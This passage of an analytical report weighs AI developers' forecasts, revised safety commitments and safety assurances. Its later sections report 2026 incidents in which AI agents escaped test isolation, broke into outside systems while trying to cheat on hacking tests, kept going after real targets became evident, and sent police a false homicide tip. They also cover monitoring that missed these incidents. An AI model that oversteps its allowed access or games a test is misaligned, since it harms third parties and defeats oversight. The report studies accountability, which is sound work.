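|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
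| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On a logarithmic score, the experts' lead over the four questions adds up to about six bits, or 65 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because the results were not independent. Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have done badly on all four.

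The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. In each field the experts had predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

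The individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so they were a weak test. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

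The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An observer therefore could not have used the accuracy scores to decide whether to side with the worried or the unworried participants.

It would be a mistake to conclude that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. Nobody yet knows which estimates for 2100 are right, so the tournament could only test whether accurate forecasters *agree* about long-run risk. It also had limited power to detect a modest relationship. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between skill and some view, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill instead of luck, then

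$$\text{observed correlation} = \rho\sqrt{\lambda}$$

If $\rho$ and $\lambda$ were both 0.25, the observed correlation would be about 0.13, which is below the threshold of about 0.15 for statistical significance with 169 participants.

The long-run estimates may also be noisy. When the institute asked the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

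The tournament's lesson for AI companies is fairly narrow. Predicting benchmark scores well does not give a developer special authority on whether AI will be catastrophic this century. But most safety assurances are about a system that exists now, and the company has evidence about it that no participant in the tournament had about 2100. The tournament also measured the judgement of people who had no product to sell and little reason to mislead anyone, so it has almost no bearing on whether a company that misleads on one subject will mislead on another. The experts did not resemble a developer's staff either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

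The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Observers will then be able to check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight, which is closer to what they need to know.

### The same people on capabilities and on danger

A closer comparison comes from the online survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly good. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, and here Epoch AI judged the results mixed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from "low" to "medium" and a 65% chance for model autonomy, compared with the 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three rose.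 (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade it.)

These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by guessing 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to prove that the group was bad at predicting danger, but its good forecasts on benchmarks did not guarantee good forecasts about danger.

Many respondents correctly argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new biological threats, but they wrongly expected it not to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the "high" rating. They could extrapolate a score, but they misjudged what the ability would let people do. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the test of hacking skill, because these would attract scrutiny. Developers reported them anyway, so this suspicion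 made the forecasts worse, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

### Candour and skill

A track record measures both candour and skill. Candour is honesty, including about bad news, and in the model it is the same on every subject. Skill is competence, which can differ from one subject to another. Merdes and colleagues note that other researchers divide reliability into finer parts, such as truthfulness, bias and accuracy, but candour and skill are enough for the present question.

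Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer is candid. The developer then misses a capability forecast. Forecasting is hard, so a candid source might miss half the time. One that exaggerates for attention might miss 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{candid} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 59\%$$

Now suppose that instead the developer misstates a fact it could easily have checked, such as the result of a test it has already run. A candid source might do this by accident 5% of the time, and an uncandid one 40% of the time:

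$$P(\text{candid} \mid \text{misstatement}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 23\%$$

An uncandid source is 8 times as likely as a candid one to make the misstatement, but only 1.6 times as likely to miss the forecast. It would take between four and five independent misses to count as much against a source's candor as one misstatement.

To see what this means for safety, let $c$ be the probability that the developer is candid and $s$ the probability that its tests would catch a dangerous system. Assume for simplicity that a safe system always gets an assurance and that an uncandid developer always gives one. A dangerous system then goes without an assurance only if the tests catch the danger *and* the developer is candid, which has probability $cs$ if the two are independent. The likelihood ratio of an assurance is therefore

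$$\frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \neg T)} = \frac{1}{1 - cs}$$

The table applies this to an observer who is undecided about whether a system is safe.

| What the observer has learned | Candour ($c$) | Safety skill ($s$) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 69% |
| The developer missed a capability forecast | 0.59 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 66% |
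| The developer misstated a checkable fact | 0.23 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |
| The safety tests catch half as much as the observer thought | 0.70 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 58% |

A missed forecast barely weakens the assurance, because it mostly reflects forecasting skill, which isn't in the formula. A misstatement on any subject, however, removes most of the assurance's force. Evidence about candour therefore carries over to more subjects than evidence about skill. Skill at safety testing matters just as much as candour, since an assurance from a perfectly candid company whose tests catch nothing still has a likelihood ratio of 1, but an observer has to judge that skill from the safety tests themselves.

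These results depend on numbers that the observer has to guess. If a candid but disorganised company would misstate a checkable fact 20% of the time instead of 5%, the same misstatement would lower confidence in its candour only to 54%. Before treating an error as a sign of dishonesty, an observer should ask how often a careful and honest company would make it, and whether the company corrected it unprompted. At the original 5% error rate, getting a checkable fact right raises confidence only from 70% to 79%, because the uncandid source in this example also gets such facts right 60% of the time.

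The model also explains why Greenblatt cared more about what Amodei said after his coding forecast than about the forecast being wrong. Amodei could have looked up the share of code that AI was writing at Anthropic in October 2025. But he qualified his claim in the same conversation, which a candid speaker would be more likely to do, so the drop to 23% would be much too harsh.

Given the research on superforecasters, skill in one subject probably carries over in part to others. The formula for observed correlations can account for this. If skill at forecasting and skill at safety testing had a true correlation of 0.5, and a quarter of the variation in developers' forecasting records came from skill, a developer whose record was one standard deviation below average would probably be about $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.25$ standard deviations below average at safety testing. The 0.5 is a guess,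 and with only two or three scored forecasts per company, the share due to skill could be well under a quarter.

### Which way would the error run?

An observer who decides that a company overestimates how fast AI will progress can't tell from that alone whether the company overstates or understates the danger. A company that exaggerates the power of its systems may exaggerate the danger too, since a more powerful system can do more harm. But if it exaggerates to win customers, it has a reason to play the danger down. Its staff may also be optimists who expect both rapid progress and a good outcome.

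The tournament's results are mixed. The AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and also saw more danger, which suggests the two views may be linked. But the participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of their disagreement about danger must have come from something other than their short-run forecasts.

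One forecaster's errors can also run in different directions. Respondents to the survey on 2025 overestimated progress on a software test and how much the American public would worry about technology, but underestimated progress on the hacking test and biological risk. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her own survey forecasts and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

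When a danger is rare, doubt about a company's estimate raises the expected risk even if the observer has no idea which way the company is biased, because a small probability has more room to rise than to fall. If a company puts the chance of a serious accident at 2%, for example, an observer might think the true figure is equally likely to be three times as high or a third as high. The observer's expected risk is then the average of 6% and 0.67%, or about 3.3%.

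There is no reason to expect the same bias in a company's interview forecasts and in its formal findings that trigger new precautions, because the two have different consequences for the speaker. Anthropic's assurance that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research was also a modest claim about the model's abilities. If Amodei's premature coding forecast reflects a habit of overestimating capabilities, it makes the assurance slightly more believable, since a company with that habit should rarely overlook an ability its model already has. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's earlier models had already crossed the threshold, which would mean that the company had underestimated its own progress.

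### Same leaders, different work

The best argument for extending distrust of a company's forecasts to its safety claims is that the same people are in charge of both. A company's leaders make the bold forecasts, set launch dates and have the final say over what it publishes about safety, all under the same pressures from investors and rivals. If they let a flattering statement stand in one area, they could do so in another. Their habits may also spread through the company. Goldman argues that people trained by proven experts will probably share their teachers' knowledge and methods, and a company could pass on carelessness with facts in much the same way. Sometimes the subjects also overlap. An assurance that a model can't yet automate research is a judgement about capabilities, so a company's record of measuring capabilities bears on it directly.

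The case against carrying the record over is that safety work differs from forecasting. A chief executive may make a forecast off the cuff, while a system card takes teams of specialists who try to break safeguards and look for hidden misbehaviour. Extrapolating a trend helps little with either task. Safety teams also get less feedback. A forecast about a benchmark can be clearly checked within a year or so, but a safety team may never find out which dangers it missed, because a flaw can go unnoticed or do no harm. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise in making decisions emerges only under certain conditions. Learning from mistakes seems necessary for anyone to become an expert.

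Weak feedback may change how people reason, as well as how much they learn. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If so, someone could be careful only on questions that others will soon check, and a good record on those questions would give observers false confidence in that person's other forecasts.

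The argument from shared leadership is mainly about candour and the argument from different work is mainly about skill, so an observer can largely accept both. How much control the leaders have over a given assurance remains uncertain. If they decide its wording, a misstatement elsewhere should lower confidence in its candour from 70% to 23%. If an independent safety team decides the wording, confidence might stay at 70%. An observer who thinks the two cases equally likely should be about 46% confident. It therefore helps to find out who signed off on the assurance and whether that person could have published a bad result against the chief executive's wishes.

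## Have developers kept their safety promises?

A company has far more control over whether it keeps a promise than over whether its forecast comes true, so a broken promise is stronger evidence about the company than a wrong forecast. It also reflects the company's willingness more than its skill. A company may have a good excuse if the promise proves impossible to keep, or if keeping it would do more harm than breaking it. The excuse is more convincing if the company could not have foreseen the problem when it made the promise, and if it announced the change before keeping the promise became a burden.

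### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple signed up in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and judged each company on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately graded every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 grades, and the whole team settled the rest.

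The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the other two companies can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, which matches the 17% average the study gives in one place but not the 22.9% it gives in another. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards, where the average was 34%.

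These scores measure public evidence of compliance, not how often companies kept their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies had nothing to watermark because they made no such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

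Some of the promises were too vague to break. The companies agreed to "advancing privacy", for example, without specifying what would count. Others were easy to keep. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Observers learn most from a specific promise that the company would rather not keep, such as a promise to stop developing a valuable model.

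### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards the company had to have ready before its models became capable enough to need them. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

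The policy always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, traces how it changed. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe seemed imminent. The policy's second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

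Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, includes a list of earlier changes. The main ones, together with those of version 3.0 itself, are:

| Date | Old term | New term |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and adapt without human help triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing and faster preparation |
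| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever the safeguards go up a level |
| May 2025 | Security must stop insiders, except highly sophisticated ones under a state's control | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders or any under a state's control |
| February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Delay if needed, but only with a clear lead or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
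| February 2026 | Extra duties once AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Extra duties once AI can compress two years of progress into one |

The last change affects assurances as well as commitments, because a developer that moves a threshold can make "this model does not cross it" true without changing the model. Under the old terms, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would also have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which it no longer promises to do.

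When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that he didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

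Williams and Freund report that another reason was the old policy's incentive for Anthropic not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force a costly pause. If so, the strict promise made the company's assurances less informative, because it raised the chance that Anthropic would call a dangerous model safe.

Competition was hardly a surprise to Anthropic, which had written exceptions for reckless rivals into the first two versions of its policy. But Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule before being forced to stop, which counts in its favour.

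Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping a promise that Anthropic would not honour. They note that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place, but also that many people had believed the pause was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. Version 3.0 describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which leaves out the exception.

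### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could make such an adjustment only if overall risk did not increase. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but the revision also allowed OpenAI to loosen its rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

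In February 2025, Meta (2025) promised that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger, "we will stop development" and take a list of further measures. In April 2026, Meta replaced that document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where the matching sentence promises only the further measures. Meta may still be willing to stop, because it also writes that it would develop or deploy such models when it has put safeguards in place and validated them.

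Another of Meta's changes made the framework stricter by lowering the threshold from models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat to models that would "substantially contribute" to one. More models could therefore reach the threshold, but Meta is now less explicit about what it will do when one does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. One reviewer noted that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but the published finding quotes neither the old wording nor the new, so it is harder to check than the others. Google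 updated the framework again in September, adding tiers of risk to track below its red lines, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute is therefore not a neutral judge, but the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta support the finding regardless of the grades.

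The grades also show why retreats alone are a poor basis for ranking companies. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest mark, a B−. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework to weaken, so an observer who counted only retreats would rank them above companies that had published one and later weakened it.

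### What the promises were worth to begin with

A safety framework that its developer may rewrite is not an unconditional promise. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). Under its rules, the board must approve each change and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has in effect promised to follow the policy or announce that it has changed it.

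An observer can allow for this by multiplying three probabilities: that the rule will still exist when the danger arrives, that none of its exceptions will apply, and that the company will then do what the rule requires. Suppose an observer in 2025 thought these were 80%, 50% and 90% for Anthropic's old promise to pause. The chance of a pause was then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

The new terms require a delay in fewer situations. If the 50% falls to 25%, the chance of a pause halves to 18%. Someone who had taken the old promise as unconditional, and put the chance at 90%, would see a much larger drop. Williams and Freund were less worried than others because they already knew about the exception and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

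By mid-2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that their support depended on an arrangement in which well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop together on verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to go first. Even if all three leaders were sincere, the chance of a pause would be small unless such an agreement were likely.

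### Promises the companies kept

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards of its third safety level, as its policy required, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The work was expensive, and the company might not have done it without the policy, which Anthropic credits with driving it. But Anthropic had just made the standard easier to meet, through a change that took effect the same month and widened the range of insiders it did not have to defend against. Anthropic may be right in its argument that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

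Anthropic also met a more recent goal early. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that worked at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" of success, so the goal was not trivial, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

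Other companies have kept promises too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, which Wang and colleagues counted as fulfilling the commitment to share information with the government. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards against biological misuse, which is the kind of response that safety frameworks are supposed to produce.

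In November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay some of its work. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes the company's steps as voluntary. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. News outlets disagree about what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) says the company delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model. The difference matters because observers can see when a company releases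 a model but not when it starts training one.

The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down for safety without being forced to. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if safety required a year-long stop, or if a rival were about to overtake it. A simpler test will be whether Anthropic produces a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as it plans to do according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

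### Open revision, silent revision and breach

A company breaches a commitment when it acts against a rule that is still in force. It revises a commitment openly when it announces the change and gives its reasons, and silently when it changes the text without drawing attention to it. None of the changes to the four frameworks is clearly a breach, because each company rewrote its rule instead of breaking it. Anthropic revised its commitment openly when it dropped the pause. Meta's revision is nearer to a silent one, since Meta removed its promise to stop development without mentioning the removal in the introduction to its new framework.

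In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting requirements it had promised in 2023. Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance just two months earlier, in March. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change but linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it. The change was therefore public, but few people would have known to look for it.

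To see how much each kind of change should matter, suppose that a steadfast developer drops a promise only when circumstances really change, while an opportunistic one drops it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Suppose also that an observer is 70% confident that a developer is steadfast, and therefore expects it to keep about 74% of its promises. In the table, the second and third columns are guesses about how often each type of developer would do each thing, and the last two follow from Bayes' rule.

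| What happened to the last promise | If steadfast | If opportunistic | Belief that it is steadfast | Chance it keeps the next promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 84% | 50% | 80% | 77% |
| Openly revised | 12% | 25% | 53% | 68% |
| Silently revised | 3% | 15% | 32% | 61% |
| Breached | 1% | 10% | 19% | 56% |

The last column changes fairly little because even an opportunistic developer keeps promises that require no sacrifice. The differences are larger for a promise that does require one, such as a pause. If a steadfast developer would keep such a promise 70% of the time and an opportunistic one only 10%, the observer would start by putting the chance that it is kept at 52%. That chance would fall to 42% after an open revision, 29% after a silent one and 21% after a breach.

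A case can move up or down the table depending on when and why the company changed its promise. An open revision deserves a larger discount if the company makes it just before the old rule would have applied, as Anthropic did when it changed its security standard in May 2025. It deserves a smaller discount if several companies drop the same promise under the same pressure, because competition then explains the change better than any one company's character does. Observers should still expect less from any company's next promise to pause, since the competition remains.

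A company that hides a change in its rules gives observers reason to doubt its assurances as well as its next commitment, because it has shown a lack of candour. Observers have much less reason to doubt the assurances of a company that revises its rules openly, since it has published news that it knew would bring criticism.

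## Have developers' statements that a system is safe held up?

An assurance describes the present, so a developer can't blame a false one on changed circumstances, as it sometimes can with a broken promise. Observers can check an assurance against the evidence the company published for it, and later against what the system did. Many assurances from 2025 lacked adequate published support, though they may have been true. Events in 2026 contradicted several specific statements about how developers contain and understand their systems, but not the broader claim that a catastrophe is unlikely.

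### From test scores to conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish on their models' dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman mainly objected that the companies gave scores and a conclusion but usually didn't explain how the scores supported the conclusion.

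In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that o3 was still below that threshold. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling. A model above the threshold could easily have produced the same scores. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think o3 was still safe, for instance that answering questions is easier than helping someone in a laboratory, but it didn't give one or say what result would have changed its mind.

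Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has a similar gap. Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and gave it stronger safeguards, but that the weaker Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". The card mentioned thresholds for many tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the conclusion was based on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic had said about an earlier model that one of the biology tests could no longer validly rule out danger. The new card left out that warning and said that the models were below the threshold.

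If a company can't say which result would have changed its conclusion, a reader has to allow for the possibility that none would have. In that case, the company would have been equally likely to give the assurance whether or not the system was safe, so the assurance is not evidence of safety. That judgment would be too harsh on Anthropic here, since it declined to give the assurance for Opus 4.

Test scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's best performance. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges picking striking examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. One reader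 of the review defended high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate a model's usefulness in real work because they don't require long memory or learning on the job.

Meta correctly concluded that its model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but the tests it relied on couldn't have shown this. An observer who counts only outcomes would record a success, although a dangerous model might well have passed the same tests.

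### What later reports changed

Within about three months, the companies had changed their argument for safety. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They now argued that filters would stop people from misusing the models and that security would stop criminals from stealing them, rather than that the models were too weak to be dangerous.

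The evidence for these new claims varied widely. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a complete argument. DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters. Its modest claim about security was credible, but that level of security seemed too weak for the danger. xAI said its model refused almost all harmful requests, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, though xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrow. xAI's claim to be secure against thieves was "very implausible", since even Google didn't claim as much.

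Anthropic also began to publish its reasoning at length. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk "very low but not negligible". According to SOFX, a military news site, much of Anthropic's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones, which many people had used without seeing signs of intentional misbehaviour. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the February report that the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests.

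This is better than a bare conclusion because a reader can see where the argument might fail. The argument works only if somebody would have noticed misbehaviour in the earlier models. METR's criticism of another Anthropic report that month shows that a company can explain its reasoning without justifying its conclusion, though the explanation did give METR an argument to assess.

### The incidents of 2026

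In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had acted on outside systems without permission. Most of these incidents happened during tests of hacking skill, which developers run with some safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The main ones were:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | From 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
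| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | August | September |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had broken in while trying to cheat on a test. It wrote that such tests "run in a highly isolated environment" and that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

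A fuller account in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes both phrases look generous. An agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. The July statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, so it wasn't a lie, and OpenAI may not yet have pieced together what its staff had seen in May. But anyone who relied on the statement would have thought the isolation had failed once, when it had been failing for about eight weeks.

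OpenAI had other such cases. Kahn reports evidence from early September that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, a takeover the company had not disclosed. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a further escape and paused some training for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

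OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents and published them within a week in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they apparently mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore mostly blamed the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment.

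In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed. Researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

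The July report had also presented it as reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. That model kept going in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

One claim from July did hold up. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. It later tested this itself and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, although a separate set of filters for autonomous coding would have blocked only two.

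The first search had also missed an incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR to review, so the outside review helped expose it. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic called very low risk in February. That rating was about catastrophes, so the incident doesn't refute it. But the argument for the rating relied partly on the absence of warning signs, and Anthropic had missed one in its own records.

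Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so readers knew of the problem but not how bad it could get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and that its work on monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. The UK government's AI Security Institute had separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests.

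The false tip was a smaller failure, but it shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in an unsolved murder case. Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who had been unaware of the tip until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked.

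### Google's silence

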